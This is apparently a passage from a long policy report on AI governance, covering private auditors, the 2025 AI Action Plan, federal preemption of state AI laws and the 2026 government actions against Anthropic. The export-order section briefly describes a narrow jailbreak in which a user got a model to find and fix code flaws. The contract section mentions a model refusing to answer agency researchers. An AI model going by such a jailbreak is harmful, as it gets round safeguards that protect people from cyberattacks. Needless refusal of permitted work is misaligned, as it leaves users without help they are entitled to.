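In all of these schemes, the audited company picks the auditor and normally pays for the audit. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, who wrote the essay in The Dispatch, compares private AI governance to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 crash. People examined the agencies' failure in great detail, but only afterwards.

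Even an honest auditor wants to be hired again next year, so a company can reward leniency without mentioning it, by choosing someone else after a harsh report. Supporters can point to other measures that protect auditors' independence, which deal fairly well with bribery and divided loyalty. California and Illinois both forbid fees that depend on the result, and Ball suggested making auditors' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them could come from the industry.

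Funding auditors from another source would help. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a particular developer. The proposal, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would also let evaluators publish most of their concerns without the company's permission. Ball expected philanthropists to help pay for private governance bodies, but he was discussing the bodies' total funding, not conflicts of interest. A state could also assign auditors to companies, which would remove the incentive to please the client but end the competition for clients on which Ball's plan relies.

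Auditors are also hard to find. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it had no comprehensive standards for audits, no robust rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources. The committee largely agreed, and thought this helped explain why several earlier Californian bills, including SB 53, had lost their audit requirements in the legislature.

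One reply is that few people will train as AI auditors until companies have to hire them. The Illinois law allows about eighteen months for the market to develop between its signing and the first compulsory audits. Ball also expected AI to do much of the auditing, which would let a small team examine a large company. It may, but the team would still need to know whether the AI had missed something.

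The timing is still awkward, because California does not have to publish its criteria for IVOs until the day the Illinois audits begin, and its registry may open a year after that. The first Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has hardly any. They will probably set the standards for everyone else, which is a good reason for the first few audits to be thorough.

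### What victims give up

Under Ball's safe harbour, a developer and an IVO agree on a certificate, and a stranger later harmed by a customer's misuse loses the right to sue the developer, despite having had no say in the agreement.

The invented figures give a rough idea of how much harm certification would have to prevent to make up for victims' lost compensation. Suppose that misuse does $40 million of expected harm a year and, for simplicity, that courts award the full amount. If half goes on lawyers and administration, victims recover $20 million and bear the other $20 million themselves. With the safe harbour, courts award only a tenth of the harm and victims keep half of that, so they bear 95 percent of whatever harm remains. Certification would then have to prevent about 47 percent of the harm to leave victims no worse off. The true figure is probably lower, because many real victims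 would never sue, or would lose. But an IVO that improved only a company's paperwork would leave victims worse off.

Ball can answer that it is better to prevent an injury than to pay for it, and that the safe harbour does not protect the worst behaviour. His versions with a damage limit or a rebuttable presumption would also let victims recover more. He notes in his paper that the federal programme for people injured by vaccines, which compensates them without an ordinary lawsuit, delivers about 85 percent of the money to victims. A similar fund, paid for by certified developers, would make his bargain much fairer, but he did not include one.

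SB 813 as signed avoids the problem by leaving victims' rights almost untouched, but this gives companies little reason to join its voluntary system. The Illinois law avoids it by making audits compulsory. Someone who dislikes mandates has to choose between weakening victims' legal rights to persuade companies to accept audits and doing without most of the audits. The Illinois law is better at getting audits done, and its burden is small compared with licensing because it covers only the largest developers and gives the auditor no power to forbid anything.

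### Whether private governance weakens the state

Leicht mainly argues that Ball's plan would discourage the state from building its own capacity. In his view, the plan works only if developers fear liability. Clearer and more predictable liability law would give careful companies less reason to seek certification, so supporters of private governance have an incentive not to improve the law. Officials who can rely on private experts also have less reason to learn about AI themselves or stay in touch with the industry. Leicht adds that only government has the authority to act in an emergency.

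He also thinks the threat of lawsuits will not restrain the companies that matter most. Many AI developers believe they are building something that will transform the world, and a company that expects its next model to make it immensely rich may not care about a court case several years later. A private regulator can withdraw that company's certificate but can't stop it from releasing the model.

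Part of this criticism is unfair to Ball, because his IVOs would set standards and run audits before anyone got hurt. But membership would be voluntary, and a developer that refused to join or lost its certificate could keep selling its models. By June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in an essay quoted by the committee that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models for a few specific dangers, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that fails. His proposal uses outside testers, as Ball's does, but gives government the veto that Ball designed his plan to avoid.

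Ball's own evidence supports Leicht on the need for capable officials. He argues that agencies adopt technology slowly and that Congress underfunds them even when it likes what they do. His commission would also be an agency, and to revoke a licence it would have to decide whether an IVO was negligent. That requires staff who can tell a good test of a dangerous model from a bad one. If Ball is right about government, the commission may be too weak to police the IVOs, leaving only reputation to prevent the race to the bottom.

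His best answer is that the commission would have a much smaller job than a general AI regulator. It would watch a handful of IVOs and have no broad power to write rules, which makes it more like Alberta's rat patrol than the Food and Drug Administration. Such an office could do its work well without being large, but it would still need a budget and expert staff. Leicht sees some merit in private governance but accepts it only if government builds up its own expertise at the same time.

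California has so far planned for something smaller. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 1405* (2025), reported that an earlier version of the registry would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. Under that version, the agency would enrol auditors and take reports of misconduct, neither of which requires it to repeat an auditor's tests.

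## America's AI Action Plan and the dispute over state AI laws

California and Illinois will soon need people who can tell a good audit of a frontier model from a bad one. The federal government already employs such people at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and, seven weeks later, gave it many tasks in America's AI Action Plan.

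Dean Ball worked on the plan as an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He served there from mid-April to 11 August 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In the plan, the administration attacked AI regulation but also told agencies to prepare for dangerous AI. People who wanted only one of these things could support the whole plan as long as nobody had to choose between them.

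### Deregulation and testing in one plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its first part is mostly about removing obstacles to AI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a law firm's summary, the science office was to ask the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and the budget office would then work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Another law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission was to reconsider its final orders as well as its open investigations, including settlements that companies had already accepted. The commission rarely reconsiders final orders.

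The plan also put mild pressure on the states. Agencies that fund AI were to consider a state's AI rules and limit funding that those rules might waste. But the administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

The capacity-building measures are spread over all three parts of the plan:

- **Testing.** CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, in partnership with the companies that make them. It would also examine Chinese models and write guidance so that other agencies could run their own tests. Agencies would recruit AI researchers to do the work.
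- **Interpretability and control.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would run a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability research tries to work out why a model produces a particular output. Control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. The programme would also study robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail.
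- **Biosecurity.** Some companies make DNA to order. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. Suppliers would share information about suspicious customers.
- **Cybersecurity.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related threats. Officials would add AI failures to the government's instructions for handling cyber incidents.
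- **Energy and permitting.** Data centres would get exemptions from some environmental reviews and access to federal land. The government would try to keep existing power plants running and connect new sources to the grid faster.

Almost nothing on this list restricted AI companies. Testing was voluntary, and CAISI could not block a release. The plan justified interpretability research partly by the needs of the armed forces, which can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can explain. An official who cared only about beating China in AI could therefore support the same research as someone who feared losing control of AI.

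The DNA measure is the clearest example of a narrow safeguard, because it works whether a dangerous design came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. But a buyer without federal money can still go to a careless supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would close this gap. It would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and auditors would test the screening by trying to slip dangerous orders past it.

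Some early readers were pleasantly surprised by the plan. The blogger thezvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, found the proposals far better than the rhetoric around them. Ball's combination of views also had other support on the right. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, praises his efforts to speed up AI and also asks for more federal experts and independent testing of frontier models.

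Talk of an AI race helped to hide the differences between them. Leicht points out in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that people defended the Biden administration's limits on chip exports as a way to win the race. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then defended withdrawing the limits in the same terms. Because the goal of winning the race can support opposite policies, it can hold a coalition together, but a government can't use it to decide what to do in an emergency.

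### How much of the plan the government carried out

Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. After eleven months, Ball estimated that the government had done "30% to 40%" of it, which he called pretty good for a year (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution).

The figure is a rough guess. Ball was counting items on a to-do list, where a report counts as much as a new testing programme. Some of the work is classified, and he was estimating what someone with a security clearance would see. The government was well behind Kratsios's schedule.

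Ball saw the most progress in building and adoption. Federal energy regulators were about to speed up the connection of very large electricity users to the grid. The armed forces were supporting manufacturing startups and adopting AI faster than he had expected. He also praised the administration's work on nuclear power.

Ball was more critical of the plan itself, which he thought read like three dozen separate objectives without a strategy to connect them. He had wanted detailed proposals for particular sectors, such as hospital records and the veterans' health system, but ran out of time. The plan also contained little about governing AI. Ball said this was because the subject was politically difficult inside the administration, and because the best measures needed new laws, whereas the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. In retrospect, he wished it had explained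 what officials should do when AI became frightening, and "how not to panic".

### Where the coalition split

In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a strong ability to find and exploit security holes, officials had to decide whether the government should review new models. A White House team had spent months negotiating an executive order on such reviews. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order in May. This surprised and annoyed Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could devastate the banks.

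Wiles and Bessent revived the order with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Trump signed it around the start of June. It set up a voluntary programme under which companies could submit models for testing 30 days before release. Intelligence agencies would do most of the testing, and most of the details would be secret.

Ball opposed the order, as the administration's accelerationists did, but for different reasons. In remarks quoted by Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he called it a win for the administration's safety contingent and a loss for its accelerationists, and said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". On the podcast he accepted that dangerous cyber capabilities were real and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), which would probably lead the work. But he objected that the public might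 not know which models existed or what standards they had to meet, and that about twenty officials, most with little background in AI, were improvising a system that Congress and outside experts should have debated.

Testers need to keep some results secret, because publishing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. But the government could still disclose who runs the testing programme, how it chooses models and what it does after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether voluntary testing is becoming a licensing requirement.

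The policy analyst Dave Kasten, also quoted by Transformer, thought the 30-day period was a reasonable compromise but saw a different weakness. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it. A test before public release comes too late if the danger is theft of the model or misuse inside the company.

The winners soon quarrelled among themselves too. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI. Sacks had already moved to an outside advisory council, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their campaign for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

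### The dispute about Ball's role

Ball's criticism of the administration and his move to OpenAI in July 2026 led some officials to question how much of the plan was his. According to SmarterX's account of a *New York Post* exclusive, three officials told the *Post* that Ball had exaggerated his part in the plan. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose colleagues regularly ignored his ideas, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". The opening of the *Post* story, carried by Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, describes a heated feud and a warning that hiring Ball had put OpenAI's relationship with the White House at risk.

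Other evidence suggests that Ball had a major role in the plan, and some of it predates the feud. When he left in August 2025, MeriTalk wrote that he had "played a large role" in developing it. Soon afterwards Statecraft introduced him as the plan's "organizing author". Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says he "primarily drafted" the plan. In July 2026 Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported the attacks on him but still called him one of the plan's architects.

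Both accounts may be partly true. A mid-level adviser can write most of a document without deciding what goes into it, and senior officials can ignore him afterwards. Ball said that civil servants and junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well, while cabinet secretaries mostly reacted to events. The anonymous officials had an obvious motive to belittle him, so their account is weak evidence about the drafting, though it is better evidence about his influence on senior officials.

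### The article with Ben Buchanan

On 4 May 2026, before the fight over the executive order became public, Ball and Ben Buchanan published *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* in the *New York Times*. They disagreed about plenty, they wrote, but thought AI's effect on national security deserved a careful response from both parties. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), which summarizes the article, they asked the government to:

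- tighten export controls on advanced AI chips;
- make safety audits of frontier AI mandatory;
- have Congress and the executive branch work together on catastrophic risk, and keep it out of party politics.

With their first request, Ball and Buchanan were largely asking the government to follow its own plan. The Action Plan had called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and stricter enforcement, but the administration had since eased the controls on chips.

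The second was a bigger change for Ball, whose 2025 plan had made participation voluntary for developers. He now wanted Congress to require developers to have their safety claims and processes audited by independent expert bodies under government oversight.

The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called the audit request "the whole game", a way for Anthropic to achieve regulatory capture in the name of bipartisan wisdom. The cost of an audit is unlikely to shut out competitors because training a frontier model costs far more, as Hammond argued about disclosure duties. Capture is more likely in the choice of auditors, because whoever approves them could favour those friendly to the incumbents. The article calls for government oversight but doesn't explain how to prevent such favouritism.

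### The moratorium and the executive order on state laws

The dispute over state AI laws began before the Action Plan. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

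The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked. States could have kept their general laws on fraud or negligence, but nobody would have had to publish a safety plan or report an incident. People who feared AI catastrophe, including some who disliked most state AI bills, opposed the moratorium mainly for this reason. It would also have lasted ten years, and many of them expected superintelligence to arrive sooner than that.

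On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He asked his advisers for a federal bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

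Lawsuits and threats are a poor substitute for a federal statute. Companies still have to comply with a state law until a court blocks it. If the federal government wins, the state law disappears and no federal duty replaces it, as would also have happened under the moratorium.

### Three offers to replace what they remove

In the autumn of 2025 Ball proposed a trade in which Congress would override some state AI laws and frontier developers would take on federal transparency duties. Anton Leicht endorsed the idea and defended it a week later. In *The Devil You Know*, he described safety advocates who hoped the "tech right" would soon collapse, and members of the tech right who saw no reason to compromise when they held "all the cards". He thought both groups were overconfident.

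Critics connect Ball's support for preemption with the interests of OpenAI, which he later joined. The Revolving Door Project says that he has repeatedly backed preemption and that it is a lobbying priority for OpenAI. But he published his proposal well before he joined the company, and the proposal would have imposed duties on OpenAI that the moratorium did not.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning states work out a common law first and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. The plan starts from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, SB 315. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased weights and shield whistleblowers. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. Companies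 that broke the rules would face enforceable penalties. OpenAI also opposes giving companies blanket safe harbours from liability, which separates its plan from Ball's private governance paper.

The more original part is about CAISI. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not forbid their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

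Like licensing, this happens before release, but the developer decides whether to release the model. If CAISI lacks the staff or equipment to finish by the deadline, the company may release the model without penalty. The deadline stops officials from blocking a release by delaying the tests, but it also means that underfunding CAISI would allow models to be released untested. OpenAI would therefore give CAISI new tasks gradually, as the agency's resources grow.

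*In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) focuses on how OpenAI's position differs from the administration's. Trump's order had put intelligence agencies largely in charge of secret testing. OpenAI wanted compulsory testing led by a civilian office, with public results.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer called it "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". The bill would give CAISI formal legal authority and $100 million a year, and would impose transparency requirements on large developers similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also fund efforts to understand how AI affects jobs.

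Its audits go further than those in Illinois. CAISI would license IVOs, the private auditors that Ball had proposed, and frontier developers would have to hire one regularly. The IVO would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether its precautions are enough to deal with catastrophic risks. If they aren't, the IVO would say what the company should do differently.

The draft did not require companies to follow the IVO's advice, but one of Trahan's aides told Transformer that the final bill would require them to do what the IVO considered necessary. This would bring the bill much closer to licensing, because an auditor who thought a model too dangerous to release could presumably demand that the company hold it back. Companies would choose their own auditors, which makes such a demand less likely but also weakens the protection.

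| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and threats to funding | Nothing yet; a request for a federal bill |
| Ball's proposal, 2025 | Congress overrides some AI laws | Transparency duties for frontier developers |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Congress overrides laws on frontier safety | Transparency, annual audits, incident reports and CAISI evaluations without a veto |
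| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | No state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years | Transparency, audits by licensed IVOs and $100 million a year for CAISI |

### Whether Congress should override the states

The usual case for preemption is that fifty sets of rules burden a national market. A startup may need a lawyer for every state where it has customers, while a large company already has them. The democratic objection to state laws is that they can affect people who have no vote on them. Developers don't train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone.

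The democratic objection is much stronger against a law like SB 1047 than against SB 53. People all over the country might lose access to a model if California forbade its release. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan burdens Texans very little, and they can read the plan too.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has a similar problem. Ball said in June 2026 that the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois were "remarkably similar", and that frontier safety laws were the best-written part of state AI policy. He found the real confusion in the hundreds of state laws on synthetic media and in conflicting state rules on consumer protection and prices set by algorithms. Illinois had reserved mental health services for humans, which on his reading could make it illegal for a chatbot to help a user who says he is sad.

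Yet both OpenAI's blueprint and the Great American AI Act are designed mainly to displace frontier safety laws. The Act would let states keep regulating the "deployment" of AI, presumably including the Illinois rule on therapy. Displacing frontier safety laws is the wrong place to start if the aim is to spare small companies a confusing mixture of rules. Ball made the same complaint about many supporters of preemption, although he still supports a federal law.

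A better reason to make frontier safety a federal responsibility is that Washington has expertise the states lack. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified information, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any state agency. A common standard also lets one good audit meet everyone's requirements, so scarce auditors don't have to repeat it. These arguments support building up CAISI, but they don't show that states have to stop legislating first.

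Opponents of preemption answer that states have done nearly all the useful work so far. Ball credited states with more progress on IVOs than he would have guessed a year earlier, citing the Illinois audit law and bills in Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio. He concluded that states as laboratories of democracy were "working fine" for frontier safety. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium, none of these efforts could have produced a binding rule, and OpenAI would have had no common state model to recommend to Congress.

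Preemption also prevents states from strengthening their laws later. Transformer makes this point against the Great American AI Act, noting that Congress has so far produced no wins on frontier safety. It adds that the ban on "development" laws might cover some child safety bills, which the draft does not adequately replace. Some senior Republicans, however, already thought the ban was too narrow.

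Leicht thinks the trade is worthwhile anyway, because the bill would start building the federal institutions that everyone agrees are missing, and waiting for a friendlier Congress could waste years. The argument is strong if dangerous models are coming soon, since a testing office needs time to hire people and develop methods. A three-year override also does much less damage than a ten-year one, because the states can legislate again sooner if Congress fails.

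The trade is risky mainly because a ban on state laws can take effect on the day the president signs it, while CAISI would still need to hire staff, write standards and license auditors. A federal ban could cancel Illinois's compulsory audits, which are due to begin in January 2028, before any federal auditor was ready. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is working. Companies would then have to follow state rules for a little longer, which would give them a reason to want CAISI properly funded.

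### After the November elections

In June, Transformer doubted that the bill would advance. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections, and Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. By early October, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and Trump had turned to a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 first meets in January 2027. Bills don't carry over between Congresses, so unfinished ones will have to be reintroduced and voted on again. New York's RAISE Act is also due to take effect in January 2027, when SB 53 will have been in force for a year. For now, binding rules on frontier safety come mainly from the states.

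On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre appears to be CAISI, the federal testing office, under a new name, and is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. OpenAI had wanted the centre's director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, but that offers limited protection from White House pressure because the president can dismiss cabinet members. Publishing the centre's methods and findings would protect it better, since outsiders could then check whether a company had actually failed a test or had only displeased the White House.

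## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. By early March, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security. In June, a separate order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all its customers. Officials already had the powers to do all this without a law about AI. People who want a capable state without AI licensing had mostly worried about new powers that Congress might create.

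### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people without any human involvement.

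That autumn the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators never had in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

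Officials said they had no immediate plans for either use. They objected to a private company setting any limits on the armed forces, and feared that Anthropic might interfere during a battle. In a March interview quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained of depending on a provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The limits could also apply to the department indirectly, through another contractor that had built its product on Claude. But Lin found that the limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

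On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never claim a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

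Trump posted his order to the agencies on social media at 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. Rosen (2026), in a comment for the University of Oxford, called it an unprecedented move against an American company. The department gave itself six months to stop using Claude, while reportedly relying on it extensively in the war with Iran.

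### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies in wartime. The two courts' final rulings also conflicted.

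| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Skipping the required notice | Unlawful and harmful | A harmless error |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to failed contract talks |
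| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The judges upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin thought the government's case was very weak. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after delivery, but later dropped this claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and the reason it gave for distrusting Anthropic was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also kept negotiating with the company it portrayed as a saboteur, telling it "we are very close here".

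The D.C. Circuit's majority required much less. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also relied on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department argued that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

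The fear is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority stressed AI's unpredictability at the hearing in May. If all these models are unpredictable, unpredictability can't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The refusals at the agency don't explain it either. According to Lin, they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because it had rejected a contract clause.

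The ruling therefore matters to companies outside AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to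 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the department can exclude Claude from its contracts, although Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. Michael has not softened his position. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. These limits are much broader than the two that Lin says Anthropic insisted on.

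### The export order of June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a binding order. Trump's recent executive order had only invited companies to submit new models for testing, mostly in secret.

The order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a new model that Anthropic had released to the public, and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. It covered foreigners living in the United States, and even Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure it complied, the company shut off both models for everyone.

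According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

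Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which work in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that its own staff, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could prevent all narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model.

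This is only the company's account, and it had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Officials might have had classified evidence that they couldn't put in a letter. A request to repair code can also be dangerous, since anyone who knows where a flaw is can exploit it. But a government that recalls a product used by hundreds of millions of people should at least tell its maker what is wrong with it.

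The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Anton Leicht describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to show officials how its safeguards worked before they would accept Fable's release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also changed the voluntary testing programme, because a company that knows officials can switch off its product with a letter has a strong reason to volunteer.

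### Ball's case for Anthropic

Dean Ball wrote *Clawed* for Hyperdimensional about a week after Hegseth's announcement. It opens with the death of his father and compares the American republic to a patient in a hospice. Its argument is more restrained and concedes a good deal to the government. Ball thinks it doesn't sound right for a company to limit how the armed forces use technology. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy than a technical limit, as if a jet's manufacturer had forbidden the air force to fly above a certain altitude rather than just declining to certify the jet above it. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept such terms, and that companies shouldn't ask for them.

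But two administrations had accepted these terms, and no law forbade them. Ball says the department should have cancelled the contract and announced that it would no longer accept policy limits. It could have adopted a procurement rule requiring subcontractors to waive such terms in classified work. Anthropic would then have lost its classified military business but kept its other business. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's claim that no milder measure would work, but it is hard to see why Ball's rule would have failed.

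Ball considers Hegseth's threat an attack on private property. He imagines the government offering to buy everyone's search history from Google and designating the company a supply chain risk if it refuses. Google would be paid, but it couldn't set terms or walk away. The analogy fits the attempt to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors, including those that supply its chips and computing power. It wouldn't fit an ordinary cancelled contract, because nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. Ball called the attempted cutoff an intention to commit "corporate murder", though he expected Anthropic to survive.

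Anthropic has survived very well so far. Ball predicted that the designation would make investors charge AI companies more for capital, yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company says the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, so the share sale doesn't prove that there was no harm. Ball had also allowed that if AI was improving very fast, customers might want American models whatever the political risk, and he thought this was probably the case.

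He was too hopeful about the politics. After Lin's first ruling, he told Reason that Anthropic had won "a kind of Randian victory". He meant that the government would learn it couldn't push such companies around, but a few months later officials switched off Fable.

The dispute also brought together people who usually disagree about the state. Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and Fathom filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. A believer in state capacity can want the Pentagon to buy software well and still object when it tries to ruin a vendor. The Cato Institute, which represents an older libertarianism more suspicious of the state, joined civil liberties groups in a brief in each case. The California brief is the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

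### Why Ball prefers public rules to secret tests

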